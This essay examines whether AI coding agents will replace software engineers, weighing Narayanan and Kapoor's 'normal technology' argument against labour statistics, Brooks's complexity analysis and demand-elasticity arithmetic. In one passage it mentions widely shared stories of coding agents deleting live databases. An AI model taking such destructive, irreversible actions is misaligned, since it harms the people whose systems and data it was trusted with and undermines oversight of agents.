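# AI coding tools and the jobs of software engineers: the normal-technology view

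## The claim and the terms it needs

Software engineering is the work of deciding what a computer program should do, designing and writing it, and keeping it running once people depend on it. About 1.7 million people in the United States worked as software developers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* (2026). Part of their work is writing code, the instructions that a computer follows. Since 2022, AI tools have done a growing share of this coding. The newest tools, called coding agents, take a task described in ordinary English, then read and edit files, run programs and correct their own work. People who accept all these facts still disagree sharply about what they mean for engineers.

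The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their June 2026 newsletter essay, *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, that engineers are still employed even though agents already write most code. Better models alone will not change this, they say, because even instant and perfect code-writing would be a small step from the present. People must still decide what to build and answer for what they deliver. Software is a demanding test of this claim, since AI is further along there than in any other profession, adoption has been very fast and few regulations stand in the way. If even software avoids mass layoffs, they reason, most other professions are better protected still.

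The claim is about total demand for engineers, which is narrower than the title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect many individual careers to be rocky. The claim is also partly a recommendation, because they say that if the technical barriers fall one day, societies can still choose, through norms, law and policy, to keep people accountable for software. That makes the "won't" hard to test, since different evidence would count against a forecast about what models can do and a hope about what legislators will do.

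The claim builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay describes four stages through which AI moves from the laboratory into the economy. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, that extend what AI can do. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the sequence with coding, starting with the language model, followed by the AI code editor, then individuals who make simple apps for themselves, and eventually software tailored to each user. Each stage has its own speed limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take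 decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so improving the system's design cannot remove them.

The rival claim is that once agents can do the work, firms will stop paying people to do it, and mass job losses will follow. Mei Nagappan, a software engineering professor, attributes talk of the end of the profession to the heads of technology companies. In the University of Waterloo's interview *Is software engineering dead?*, Nagappan says they want to impress investors and points out that they are still hiring engineers. They may have that motive and still be right. Supporters of the claim can also reasonably reply that agents this capable are very recent, so the losses have not had time to arrive.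 *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a more general version of the claim, that a sufficiently powerful AI will overcome any organisational obstacles to its effects. It attributes this view to many AI chief executives and even some of the industry's fiercest critics. Supporters of the rival claim and of the normal-technology view both accept that machines will write the code. They disagree about whether more capable AI will also take over the rest of the engineer's job.

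### What "replace" can mean

The word covers four different events, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them. An AI can do a task that a person used to do. A firm can remove a job, through a layoff or by leaving a vacancy open. An occupation can shrink, so that fewer people nationwide hold such jobs. Or an occupation can keep growing, but more slowly than it would have without AI.

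In an invented example, a team of ten engineers works a total of 400 hours a week and spends 160 of them writing code. Agents take over all the coding, but instructing them and checking their output adds 60 hours of work, so the team can now produce the same software in 300 hours. The firm has a long list of features that customers will pay for, so the team spends the spare 100 hours building those, and output rises by a third. All ten engineers stay, and an eleventh joins in the spring, as the firm had planned before it bought the agents. The agents have taken over the whole task of writing code without eliminating any jobs or changing the size or growth of the occupation.

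Now suppose that customers want no more software than before. The firm needs seven and a half engineers, two people happen to leave, and nobody replaces them. Two jobs have disappeared without a layoff. The occupation may still grow. If a hospital across town can now afford its own software and hires three engineers, eleven people do this work instead of ten. But if the firm would have grown to thirteen engineers without agents, growth has slowed even though the headcount rose. The two additional engineers who would have been hired can't be identified. They appear only in a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

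Outright removal of an occupation by automation is rare. Of the 270 jobs in the 1950 US census, Narayanan and Kapoor note, automation has eliminated one, the elevator operator. Telegraph operators vanished too, but by a different route: people stopped needing telegrams. For software, the evidence that the two authors themselves cite points to slower growth. Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found that employment is still rising, but by about 3 percentage points a year less than in their no-AI counterfactual. Official projections have moved the same way. An earlier one, which the careers site MyFuture carries, had jobs for developers and software testers growing 17% between 2023 and 2033, and the current one has 10% between 2025 and 2035. (The decades differ, and a projection can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.)

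Economists use "displacement" to mean a fall in demand for workers caused by technology, whether firms dismiss people or never hire them. A three-point slowdown therefore counts as some displacement if AI caused it, but it is far short of the mass job losses in the rival claim, which would require the occupation to shrink.

### Programmers and developers in US statistics

Whether the occupation is shrinking depends on how it is defined, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics separates software developers from computer programmers, a distinction that everyday speech ignores. In the Bureau's description, software developers analyse what users need, design a system to meet those needs, plan how its pieces fit together, document it, and test and maintain it. Some also write the code themselves. The Bureau treats software engineers as one type of developer. Computer programmers do a narrower job.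 According to the Bureau's *Computer Programmers* (2025), they turn the designs of developers and engineers into instructions that a computer can follow, then test and repair the result.

The two groups differ in size and prospects. The Bureau counted 1,717,800 developers in 2025 and 121,200 programmers in 2024, a ratio of roughly fourteen to one. Developers earned a median of $135,980 in 2025 and programmers $100,390. The Bureau projects that the number of developers will grow 10% from 2025 to 2035 and the number of programmers will fall 6% from 2024 to 2034. It attributes the decline partly to automation, including AI. But the number of programmers was falling long before language models could have been a cause. FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows 689,000 full-time programmers in 2000 and 485,000 in 2007.

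These figures are hard to reconcile. The FRED series comes from a household survey, so combining it with the 121,200 figure would not produce a valid trend. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, gives 250,000 programmers and 2.25 million developers for 2025, both well above the Bureau's figures. The Federal Reserve economists define their "coders" by skills, which covers a much broader set of jobs than either official category. Job titles don't reliably show which category a job belongs to. O*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers*, an entry in an occupational database, lists "Java Developer" among the titles that programmers report.

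The Bureau of Labor Statistics also says that the duties of programmers and developers overlap in some businesses, and it expects developers to take over some of the more skilled programming tasks. When a firm gives a programmer a developer's title and a little design work, one occupation loses a worker and the other gains one, even though the work has barely changed. So a steep fall in the number of people counted as programmers is weak evidence that AI is replacing software engineers, and growth in the number counted as developers slightly overstates the evidence that it isn't.

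### From request to release

Suppose customers of an online shop complain that they are charged postage twice when they change the delivery address at the checkout. Someone at the shop records the complaint as an issue, an entry in a shared list of tasks. Many teams keep this list on GitHub, a website where developers store code and coordinate their work. The next step is specification, in which the team decides what the program should do. The team has to decide whether the program should recalculate the postage for the new address or keep the earlier quote, and whether past customers get a refund.

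*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual steps from there. A developer takes the issue and opens a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect anyone else's. The developer finds the fault, changes some lines in perhaps two files, and records the changes with a short description as a commit, which the team can later reverse. The developer then opens a pull request to tell colleagues that the proposed change is ready for review. They inspect it, ask for modifications if needed, and merge it into the main branch. At some point the team packages the main branch as a release, with a version number and a list of what has changed. The paper treats this as a hierarchy of six layers, each built from the one below it. From bottom to top, they are: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, whole projects and releases.

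The work continues after the release. According to DeLong, a programmer in 1995 received a fairly complete list of requirements, translated it into the exact code a machine required, and had limited responsibility afterwards. A developer in 2025 is responsible for the same code from design through to pager duty, which means being on call when it fails. If the postage fix breaks refunds at two in the morning, the developer has to deal with that too.

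### One bug fix, three generations of tools

Autocomplete, which became widely available when GitHub launched its Copilot tool in June 2022, changes little of this. The developer still finds the fault, opens the right file and starts typing the corrected postage calculation. The tool suggests the next few lines, and the developer accepts or ignores them. After ChatGPT was released that November, developers could also paste the faulty code into a chatbot and copy the answer back.

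Sync agents followed in early 2025, in products such as Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The developer describes the double charge in a sentence or two. The agent searches the code, edits the checkout and postage files, runs the tests, and tries again if one fails. The developer watches live, approves or rejects the edits, and is still responsible for getting the change into the shared code.

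An async agent works without a developer watching it. GitHub introduced its own on 19 May 2025. The developer assigns it an issue and turns to something else. The agent starts up on a rented cloud machine, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and puts its commits into a draft pull request. The developer then gets a notification, reads the proposal, and asks for revisions or merges it. Demirer and colleagues concede that the boundary between async and sync agents has blurred, because Codex and Claude Code can work either way, depending on the size of the task.

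In their model of software production, autocomplete augments developers, so each hour of a developer's own effort yields more code. Agents, the next generation, partially automate the work. They produce it, but it counts only after a person has reviewed it. The usable output at a stage is then min(a, φh), the smaller of a and φh, where a is what the agent produces, h is the hours a person spends on review, and φ is how much of the agent's work a person can clear in an hour. If an agent offers 50 fixes a day and a developer can check five an hour for four hours, the team gets 20 fixes. It still gets 20 if the agent offers 500, but it gets 40 if each fix takes half as long to check. Full automation is the limit in which φ grows without bound and the stage needs no person. In these terms, the rival claim is that φ will grow without bound at every stage, including the ones where people choose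 what to build and approve its release.

The model assumes that unreviewed code is worth nothing, but people do ship it. Narayanan and Kapoor use "vibe coding" only for cases where users tell an agent what they want and never check the code. They use "agentic engineering" for the opposite end of the range, where the person directs the agents, stays in control and is responsible for the result.

In *What Remains of Software Engineering*, Chris Paxton (2026) judges that by late 2026 the best agents can do almost any programming task that a person can describe exactly, but that they need more help choosing which problems to solve and struggle to tell good software from bad. In November, Kapoor and colleagues similarly reported rapid progress on work where success is easy to verify, and a widening gap between that and open-ended work. Paxton thinks software engineering has a future, but also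 considers it increasingly a waste of time for people to read every line of code, and would rather have agents review the code and a person check their report. If teams find they can work this way safely, φ goes up a great deal.

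## The argument that deciding and delivering resist automation

Narayanan and Kapoor compare software work to a sandwich with three layers. The top layer is deciding, which means framing the problem, specifying what the program should do and planning the work. The middle layer is executing, or designing and writing the program. The bottom layer is delivering, which involves testing the program, fitting it into the systems around it, taking responsibility for it and maintaining it. The layers are kinds of work, not stages, so a developer may move between all three in one afternoon.

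The argument is that writing code was never the main constraint on what a software team produces. The main constraints are specifying what to build, verifying it and being accountable for it, and the deep understanding of the code, the business and its environment that people need for all of this. On this view, AI shortens only the coding in between and has already done most of that, so making coding instant and perfect would change little more. This is fairly convincing as a description of 2026 but weaker as a forecast, because it depends on deciding and delivering still taking a lot of human work as AI improves.

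### One payroll change, layer by layer

Suppose a company promises its staff 25% extra for night work from 1 March and has to update its payroll program. This seemingly simple change requires someone to decide what counts as night work, such as whether a shift from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. qualifies in full or only from 10 p.m. They also have to decide whether the extra applies to overtime pay or only to basic pay, and whether holiday pay rises for people who usually work nights. To decide, the company can find some answers in its agreement with the union and get others from the payroll manager, but it has to go back to the union about the rest because nobody has thought about them.

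Executing is now the easy part. An agent finds the pay calculation, adds the rule and writes some tests. To deliver the change, the team runs February's payroll through the old and new versions and accounts for every payslip that differs. The team also checks that the tax office and the pension fund will still receive figures in the format they expect, and switches over on a date well away from payday. In April, 40 people complain that their pay is too low. Somebody has to find out why, pay them what the company owes, and make sure that May's pay is correct.

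A software project might have taken 30 hours of deciding, 20 of executing and 30 of delivering before agents. An agent that cuts the executing time to 2 hours reduces the total from 80 to 62. An instant agent would save only those last 2 hours, about 3% of what remains. Narayanan and Kapoor mean this when they call instant coding a small change from the present.

Perfect coding would be a bigger change than instant coding, though. The team spends some of its 30 delivery hours looking for coding mistakes. If that takes 12 hours, being sure the code had no mistakes would cut the total from 60 hours to 48. But it is hard to be sure. *Software Engineering is dead (again)*, by the blogger fffej, recalls that a routine for searching sorted lists, written by the programmer Joshua Bloch, went out to millions of developers and contained a bug for nine years. Even perfect code can pay the wrong people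 if the team has misread the agreement.

### How much of the work was ever coding

The distinction between writing a program correctly and working out what it should do is much older than coding agents. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, divided the difficulty of software into two parts. Essential complexity comes from the problem, whose interlocking rules and data a program must get right in any programming language. Accidental complexity comes from the tools ("accidental" here means incidental, as in Aristotle). In a payroll program, the rule for whether holiday pay rises for night workers is essential complexity. Waiting hours for a shared computer to run the program, as programmers once did, was accidental. The tax office's file format also counts as essential, however arbitrary it is, because no redesign of the payroll program will get rid of it.

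Brooks thought that most big gains in productivity had come from removing accidental work. For instance, most observers thought that programming languages closer to human notation had raised output at least fivefold. But such gains are limited by how much accidental work remains. If accidental work is a share *p* of all effort and a new tool eliminates it, the same people can produce 1/(1 − *p*) times as much, so a tenfold gain requires *p* to be at least nine tenths. Nine years later, in *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, Brooks (1995) called the true share a question of fact and guessed that it was about half or less. He noted that none of the essay's critics had put it as high as nine tenths.

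Narayanan and Kapoor's main figures on coding time come from Meyer, Barr and colleagues, in *Today was a Good Day*, a 2019 study of professional developers at Microsoft. It drew on 5,971 responses in which developers reported how they had spent their time. They did so over four months and described their previous workday, according to the newsletter DX. Coding took about 15% of the day, in the breakdown that the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2026) gives. Debugging took 14%, running tests 8% and documentation 2%, while meetings took 15% and email 10%. Earlier studies, which Meyer and colleagues summarised, had put coding anywhere between 9% and 61%. Brooks's formula turns these shares into limits on the possible gain:

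| Work that falls to zero | Share of effort | Output multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, lowest earlier figure | 9% | 1.1 |
| Coding at Microsoft | 15% | 1.2 |
| Coding, debugging, testing and documentation at Microsoft | 39% | 1.6 |
| Accidental work, upper end of Brooks's 1995 guess | 50% | 2 |
| Coding, highest earlier figure | 61% | 2.6 |
| Share that a tenfold gain requires | 90% | 10 |

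The table supports Brooks on the tenfold gain but is much less reassuring about jobs. If each engineer's output doubles and customers want no more software than before, five engineers can do the work of ten. *Software Engineers Are Not Horses*, by dr0l3, argues that displacement would require AI to clear every bottleneck and demand for software to hit a ceiling. Both would be necessary to eliminate the occupation, but a twofold gain and a ceiling on demand would be enough to halve it. The three-layer argument therefore can't show that jobs are safe unless people will also buy a lot more software as it gets cheaper.

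The range from 9% to 61% is also too wide to support the word "never", since coding was most of the job where it took 61% of the day. The share of time a step takes also doesn't show whether it is the bottleneck. A step can take two hours a week and still hold up everyone else, and a team may sit through long planning meetings because coding a bad plan would waste a lot of work.

Outsourcing provides better evidence. Western developers have cost far more than offshore ones since the 1990s, so if firms had mainly lacked cheap code, fffej argues, they would have sent most of the work abroad long ago. They didn't, on this account, because explaining the job to an outside contractor, including the back-and-forth over odd cases, often cost more than the lower rates saved. The parallel with agents is imperfect because the back-and-forth is much faster with an agent, which answers a question in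 seconds, while a contractor may take a day.

Evidence from firms that have adopted AI also fits the argument. At the travel company Agoda, individual developers produced more code but projects sped up only modestly, according to InfoQ's *AI Coding Assistants Haven’t Sped up Delivery* (2026). Leonardo Stern, an engineer there, attributes the gap to specification and verification, and cites Brooks. Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap across GitHub, where the amount of code increased far more than the number of releases.

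Time-use surveys can't show why meetings and debugging take so long, or whether AI could take them over. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, and say they found their three constraints by studying engineers' own accounts of what resists automation. Engineers know the work best, but they also have an interest in the answer. *The Structure of Engineering Revolutions* (Allsopp, 2026) compares experienced engineers' resistance to AI with the way scientists defend an established theory against awkward results. They may still be right, but engineers' testimony is better evidence of where the time goes now than of what a later model will be unable to do.

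### Whether cheap code makes deciding easier

The developer Simon Willison (2026), who largely endorses the essay, reports that AI also helps him with deciding and verifying. Brooks's own essay suggests why. Brooks wrote that clients don't know what they want and can't specify a modern program correctly until they have tried some versions of it. He therefore recommended rapid prototyping, which means quickly building rough versions for clients to try, and he classed it as an attack on the essential difficulty of software. With agents, prototypes take almost no work to build, and this reduces the work of deciding as well. The payroll team can build three versions of the night-work rule in a morning, run each on February's data, and show the payroll manager exactly whose pay differs. A question that might have taken a week of emails takes an hour.

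How much a firm has to decide about its software also depends on price, and Brooks's example is payroll. In the 1950s and 1960s, study after study found that companies wouldn't use standard payroll packages because their requirements were too specialised. By the 1980s the packages were selling widely. Neither they nor the requirements had changed much, but computers had become cheap. Someone who had paid $2 million for a machine in 1960 could imagine paying another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. Someone with a $50,000 office machine could not, and so gave up requirements that had seemed indispensable and changed the company's payroll procedures to suit the package. Coding agents may reverse this, since a company that can afford custom software again will have more to specify.

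Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to delegate more decisions as models improve, but they deny that this shrinks the top layer. Once an agent can make a decision well, a firm's competitors can get the same decision from their own agents, so it no longer gives anyone an advantage. The value of human judgement then shifts to decisions that agents can't yet make. Software also grows more complex over time, so they see no limit to this process. If agents can choose the rounding rule and the database layout, the payroll company competes on other decisions, perhaps whether to let staff draw wages on the day they earn them.

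The argument plausibly explains where the value goes, but it is a much weaker guide to how many people the work needs. A company makes thousands of small decisions about how its software should handle odd cases, and only a few about which products to offer. The payroll manager may well make those few without an engineer. Narayanan and Kapoor leave open whether today's engineers will fill the new roles, but they bet that lawyers, for example, won't build most legal software themselves. People hoped that FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, all decades-old computer languages, would soon let non-specialists write their own programs, but this didn't happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think the barrier was always the need for skilled judgement, not syntax. The old languages are a doubtful precedent, though, because an agent can prompt a payroll manager to specify whether a shift that starts at eight counts as night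 work, which COBOL could not do.

So the top layer involves both analysis and authority. The analysis consists of reading the union agreement, finding the cases it leaves open, and working out what each choice would cost. A better agent could in principle do this. Authority is needed where the company and the union haven't agreed on something about holiday pay, because no agent, however capable, can find an agreement that doesn't exist. As Narayanan and Kapoor claim, this second part doesn't depend on what AI can do, but it takes up little of the 30 hours and doesn't require an engineer.

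### Verification if agents become reliable

The argument has a similar gap at the bottom of the sandwich. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the outer layers have resisted AI for reasons other than capability limits. But they also say that teams must test and understand critical code before shipping it because today's AI is so unreliable that doing otherwise would threaten the survival of the team and its customers. Unreliability is a capability limit, and to the extent that it keeps people checking code, better models will reduce the need for those people.

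Delivery has already begun to get easier. The publisher O'Reilly reports that agents can now read and modernise old code that teams considered "too risky to touch" because only the people who wrote it understood it. It also reports that agents build the first 80% of a feature quickly but struggle with unusual cases and the connections between systems, because they lack the context. The limit Brooks identified is firmer, because even a perfect proof that a program is correct shows only that it meets its specification, and arriving at a complete specification was the hardest part. That limit protects the work of checking that the night-work rule is what the union agreed to, but not the hours people spend hunting for coding errors.

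If reliability stops being a reason for human checking, the remaining reasons are law and society's choice to keep people accountable. Narayanan and Kapoor say liability law and industry-specific rules already do much to secure this accountability. This seems to conflict with their opening claim that software has very few regulatory barriers. Both claims can be true if the rules apply to what software does and not to the work of writing it. For example, a payroll program has to comply with tax and employment law whoever wrote it, while few rules apply to a photo filter. The law would then protect engineers who work on heavily regulated software far better than it protects others.

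Liability also protects engineers' jobs less reliably than it appears to, because it usually falls on the company, which has a reason to avoid mistakes but can use either people or machines to find them. The threat of a lawsuit is a reason to employ engineers while they catch errors that agents miss, but it would become a reason to use agents if they one day caught more errors than engineers do. Companies would then be required to involve a person only if a rule said that someone qualified must approve the software.

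The engineer Addy Osmani (2026) thinks in *Own the Outer Loop* that accountability matters more as models become more powerful. Someone has to be able to explain what changed, why it was safe, and what will happen if they are wrong. Otherwise, an organisation is unlikely to ask for the work at all. Agents can draft such explanations, but a company can't discipline an agent for a false one or recover its losses from it. This gives the company a reason to want a person involved, whatever the agent's error rate.

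### Whether competition would erode the choice

Keeping people in control costs money, and some commentators doubt that firms will keep paying for it. Charity Majors, an engineer whom Willison quotes, says that teams that hold back from AI while competitors push ahead could be out of business before things settle down, but that those pushing ahead ship code faster than their engineers can read it.

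Competition would gradually erase the difference between agentic engineering and vibe coding. Vibe coding involves almost no work in either outer layer, since the user may not even be able to read the code and notices only obvious faults. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some cases between the two practices are hard to classify, but they insist that companies can't ship production software, the kind that customers depend on, by hiring unqualified vibe coders instead of engineers.

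Vibe coding is sometimes sensible. *Coding is NOT solved* (Ewerlöf, 2026) names three cases in which nobody needs to read the code: a trial version, software for one's own use, and a cyber attack, where the risk falls on somebody else. But O'Reilly estimates that vibe coding costs three to ten times as much per feature once the code passes a certain age. A payroll program that runs for fifteen years will be well past that age, so its owner has a commercial reason to pay for engineers even if no law requires it.

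Teams are more likely to drift into not checking an agent's work than to decide to stop. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* (Dubach) quotes Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who coined the term "vibe coding", as saying that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected the agent, that he trusted it more and more, and that then he was vibe coding. Osmani (2026), in *Cognitive Surrender*, thinks that most software engineers make this shift without noticing. At that point, a person may still be formally accountable but no longer understand what they have approved.

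Narayanan and Kapoor reply that reckless use is rare. A few stories of agents deleting live databases have spread widely, but they see these as "man bites dog" stories, which make the news because the behaviour is shocking and which remind other developers to be careful. This inference is reasonable for deleted databases, but it doesn't cover the more common failure, in which an engineer approves a change after a glance and nothing visibly breaks, because no newspaper would report that. The stories might also become rarer if unsupervised use became ordinary, since they would no longer be news. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the lack of data on poorly supervised, high-stakes use one of the most critical gaps in current knowledge.

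The norm is already changing, though not simply towards carelessness. At a practitioners' meeting in July, described in Infrastructure as Code (2026), participants said that agents produce too much code for anyone to read every line. Several had stopped asking whether each line was correct and now asked whether the software did what its users needed. According to one participant, Sam Ruby, the discipline that once went into reading code now goes into framing the request carefully and checking the result. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026) recommends something similar, with people "on the loop", building and managing the process in which agents work instead of leaving it alone or inspecting every line.

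This is close to what the three-layer model predicts. It also means that careful engineers now ship code no person has read. The extent to which competition erodes accountability will probably depend on who bears the losses when software fails. Payroll errors show up on payday, and the people who lose money know whom to blame, so a firm that skips its checks soon suffers for it. When the harm is slow to appear or hard to trace, a careless firm keeps its cost advantage for longer, and a careful one has to match its costs or persuade customers to pay more for careful work.

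### How many people accountability needs

Even if people stay accountable for all software that matters, there may be fewer of them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, because they expect agents to do most of the work while the person mostly supervises and controls them. The comparison supports their claim that a person remains. But one crane operator can move what would otherwise take a gang of labourers, so the number of operators depends on how much people want to build. Signing off work could take even fewer people, since one engineer could sign off the payroll of fifty companies.

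Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that accountability requires understanding, which takes time. Willison agrees, writing that however much AI assistance he gets, the value he produces will depend on how deeply he understands the problems and what the agents are building. They add that supervising agents leaves Willison mentally exhausted by 11 a.m., which suggests that one person's attention can't cover many systems. They also cite logged sessions between agents and open-source developers who volunteered to have them logged. The developers asked for help understanding existing code in 19% of cases and for new code in 13%.

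That last figure shows that understanding is a large part of the work and that agents are already helping with it. An engineer who can ask an agent how the overtime rules interact will learn a payroll system faster than one who traces them by hand, and can then take responsibility for more systems. How many more depends on what customers, courts and regulators come to accept as understanding. If reading an agent's report on the code is enough, which is roughly how Paxton would like reviews to work, a few people could take responsibility for a great deal of software. If the accountable engineer must be able to work out unaided why 40 night workers were underpaid in April, the company will need someone who knows that system well, and that person won't have time for 49 others.

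## Whether cheaper software raises demand for engineers

If agents let one engineer be responsible for five payroll systems instead of one, the other four engineers will have work only if customers buy far more software. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that people buy much more software when it gets cheaper, and that this creates more work for engineers because AI doesn't replace them. Commentators often call this Jevons' paradox, because Jevons observed in 1865 that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that the paradox creates jobs only if demand rises strongly when prices fall and the technology is a poor substitute for the worker.

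### The arithmetic of a price cut

A hypothetical firm builds booking systems for dentists. Each system takes 1,000 hours of engineers' time, wages are the only cost, and competition keeps the price equal to the cost. If AI agents halve the hours, the price halves too. The firm then needs as many engineers as before if dentists buy twice as many systems, and has to hire more if they buy three times as many.

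Let *l* be the labour that a unit of software now needs, as a fraction of what it needed before, and let ε be the price elasticity of demand. The price is multiplied by *l*, so the quantity sold is multiplied by *l*^(−ε). Employment is labour per unit times quantity, so it is multiplied by *l* × *l*^(−ε), or *l*^(1−ε). Higher productivity therefore adds jobs when ε is above 1 and removes them when ε is below 1, as the economist James Bessen showed in *AI and Jobs* (2018).

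Wages are rarely a firm's only cost, though. If the firm spends half its money on other things, such as computing and sales, halving the labour cuts the price by only a quarter. Dentists then get a smaller discount and buy fewer extra systems. The table shows how employment changes in both cases when labour per unit halves.

| Price elasticity of demand | Employment if labour is the whole cost | Employment if labour is half the cost |
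|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 58% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 141% | 77% |
| 2.5 | 283% | 103% |

When labour is half the cost, the elasticity of demand must be about 2.4 for employment to hold steady. It must be higher if the agents are expensive, or if the firm has few competitors and keeps the savings as profit.

The other costs also limit how far the price can fall, and this matters more as agents improve. With an elasticity of 2.5, halving the labour per unit of software leaves employment almost unchanged. But if agents eliminate nine tenths of that labour, the price falls only to 55% of its old level, sales rise about four and a half times, and employment drops to 45% of its old level. Bessen writes that faster technical change creates jobs faster if demand is elastic enough and AI doesn't replace people completely. That follows in a model where labour is the only cost, but when there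 are other costs, a big enough saving in labour reduces employment at any fixed elasticity.

### Slow customers and good substitutes

Customers also need time to respond. A dentist who has just signed a three-year contract won't buy a new system just because the price has halved. If the elasticity is 0.5 at first and 1.5 in the long run, employment falls to 71% of its starting level before it climbs to 141%. In practice, savings arrive gradually, so the dip would be shallower, but engineers could still have some bad years even if the market eventually employs more of them.

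Some evidence from firms fits a slow response. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,425 large firms that used GitHub's service for businesses. Firms that bought Copilot went on to employ 1.8% more software engineers, but their engineering teams had already been growing before they bought it. Raymond and Dillon therefore used the dates of contract reviews, which firms and GitHub had set before Copilot launched. A review gave GitHub a chance to sell Copilot, so firms with early reviews tended to adopt it sooner. Among firms that adopted because of the timing of their review, Copilot reduced hiring of technical staff by 36% after a year, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3% to 65%. They detected no increase in departures and no change in total technical headcount.

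At these firms, then, any extra demand in the first year was too small to offset the labour saved. The study can't show whether other firms hired the people who missed out on these jobs. It also mostly covers 2023 and 2024, before coding agents spread.

All these calculations assume that each program still needs some of an engineer's time. How far that is true depends on how easily AI can replace engineers, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* contrasts a σ of 0.5, where technology is of limited use without human skill, with a σ of 5, where technology can easily replace that skill. In a standard production formula that gives AI and engineers equal weight, doubling the AI's efficiency raises output by 33% when σ is 0.5 and by 48% when it is 5. But if the AI becomes a hundred times as efficient, output almost doubles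 when σ is 0.5 and rises 43-fold when it is 5. At that point, a firm with the higher σ could dismiss every engineer and still produce 42 times as much as it once did, so demand for software would no longer create jobs for engineers, however much it grew.

### Estimates for software

Narayanan and Kapoor call software highly price elastic but give no figure, and direct estimates are scarce. In *Computers and Packaged Software*, Lu, Thompson and Tu measured how US purchases of these goods responded to income between 1992 and 2003. They found that the goods were necessities for private firms, whose spending on them rose more slowly than income, and luxuries for households, whose spending rose faster. Neither result shows how much more software firms would buy if the price halved. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) calls it an open empirical question whether cheaper production will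 expand total demand disproportionately.

The best indirect evidence comes from *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026), which divides US software output, adjusted for price changes, by the number of developers. Output per developer grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so the number of developers also rose. Bessen concludes that demand has for decades been elastic enough to create jobs, and sees little reason why a 50% productivity gain from AI would be different.

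But falling prices explain only part of the 9.3% annual growth in output. Over the same period, incomes rose, and people bought smartphones and found new uses for the internet, which would have increased demand even if software had never become cheaper. Customers also had 22 years to adjust to the 150% rise in output per developer between 2003 and 2025, and they might have much less time to absorb a 50% gain from agents. Bessen's own growth rates also suggest some displacement. If output keeps growing at 9.3% a year, the number of developers grows by about 5% a year at the older rate of productivity growth but only 3% at the newer one.

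Growing employment is also weak evidence of elastic demand because firms may well adopt agents mainly when they are expanding. Employment could then rise even if agents were slowing its growth. Economists faced the same problem when they studied American work visas. According to *Recruitment of foreigners*, firms may hire foreign computer scientists mainly when they are expanding. If so, no American loses a job to them, and the numbers of foreign and American computer scientists rise together, but American employment and wages grow more slowly than they otherwise would.

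A single elasticity of demand for all software would be misleading. A note to *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* distinguishes consumer apps, which compete for a roughly fixed amount of attention, from business software, where many processes that still depend on people could be automated. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose but total use of apps did not. A developer who commented on the essay describes a less visible kind of demand. The developer's colleagues complain that their company's product search has "degraded". It works as it always did, but they have become used to search that understands context. The company still has one search box, but meeting that expectation takes a lot more engineering.

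### Cloth, steel and cars

The main historical evidence for a demand effect comes from manufacturing. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017) examines two centuries of data on US textiles, steel and cars. In all three, employment grew along with productivity for decades, then fell while productivity kept rising. Output per worker in cotton textiles increased almost 30-fold during the nineteenth century, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth increased 100-fold, so the mills needed more workers. Makers of woven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011.

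Bessen explains this by the different uses that people have for cloth. When it is expensive, they buy only what they value most, such as a first set of clothes. Many other uses aren't yet worth the money, so a lower price brings in a lot of new demand. Later they can afford curtains too. Eventually their closets are full, and a further price cut sells little more cloth. Bessen estimated how far the price elasticity fell in each industry:

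| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The model fits the past closely but gives no way to predict the turning point. A mill owner in 1850 who expected more hiring because cloth sales had always outpaced productivity would have been right, but the same reasoning would have failed a century later. Software's long growth therefore shows that demand was elastic in the past but doesn't establish that it still is. Bessen also limited the 2018 forecast to the next 10 or 20 years, because after that markets might be saturated and AI might replace many more occupations entirely.

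Narayanan and Kapoor reply that demand for code is still far from any limit it may have. They say the amount of software has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. Software is also more like manufactured goods in general than like cloth. Dentists may one day have all the booking systems they want, but by then people may be paying for a kind of program nobody has thought of yet. This makes saturation of the whole market less likely, though it could still come sooner than it did for cloth if agents cut prices in years instead of generations.

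### Programmers since 1950

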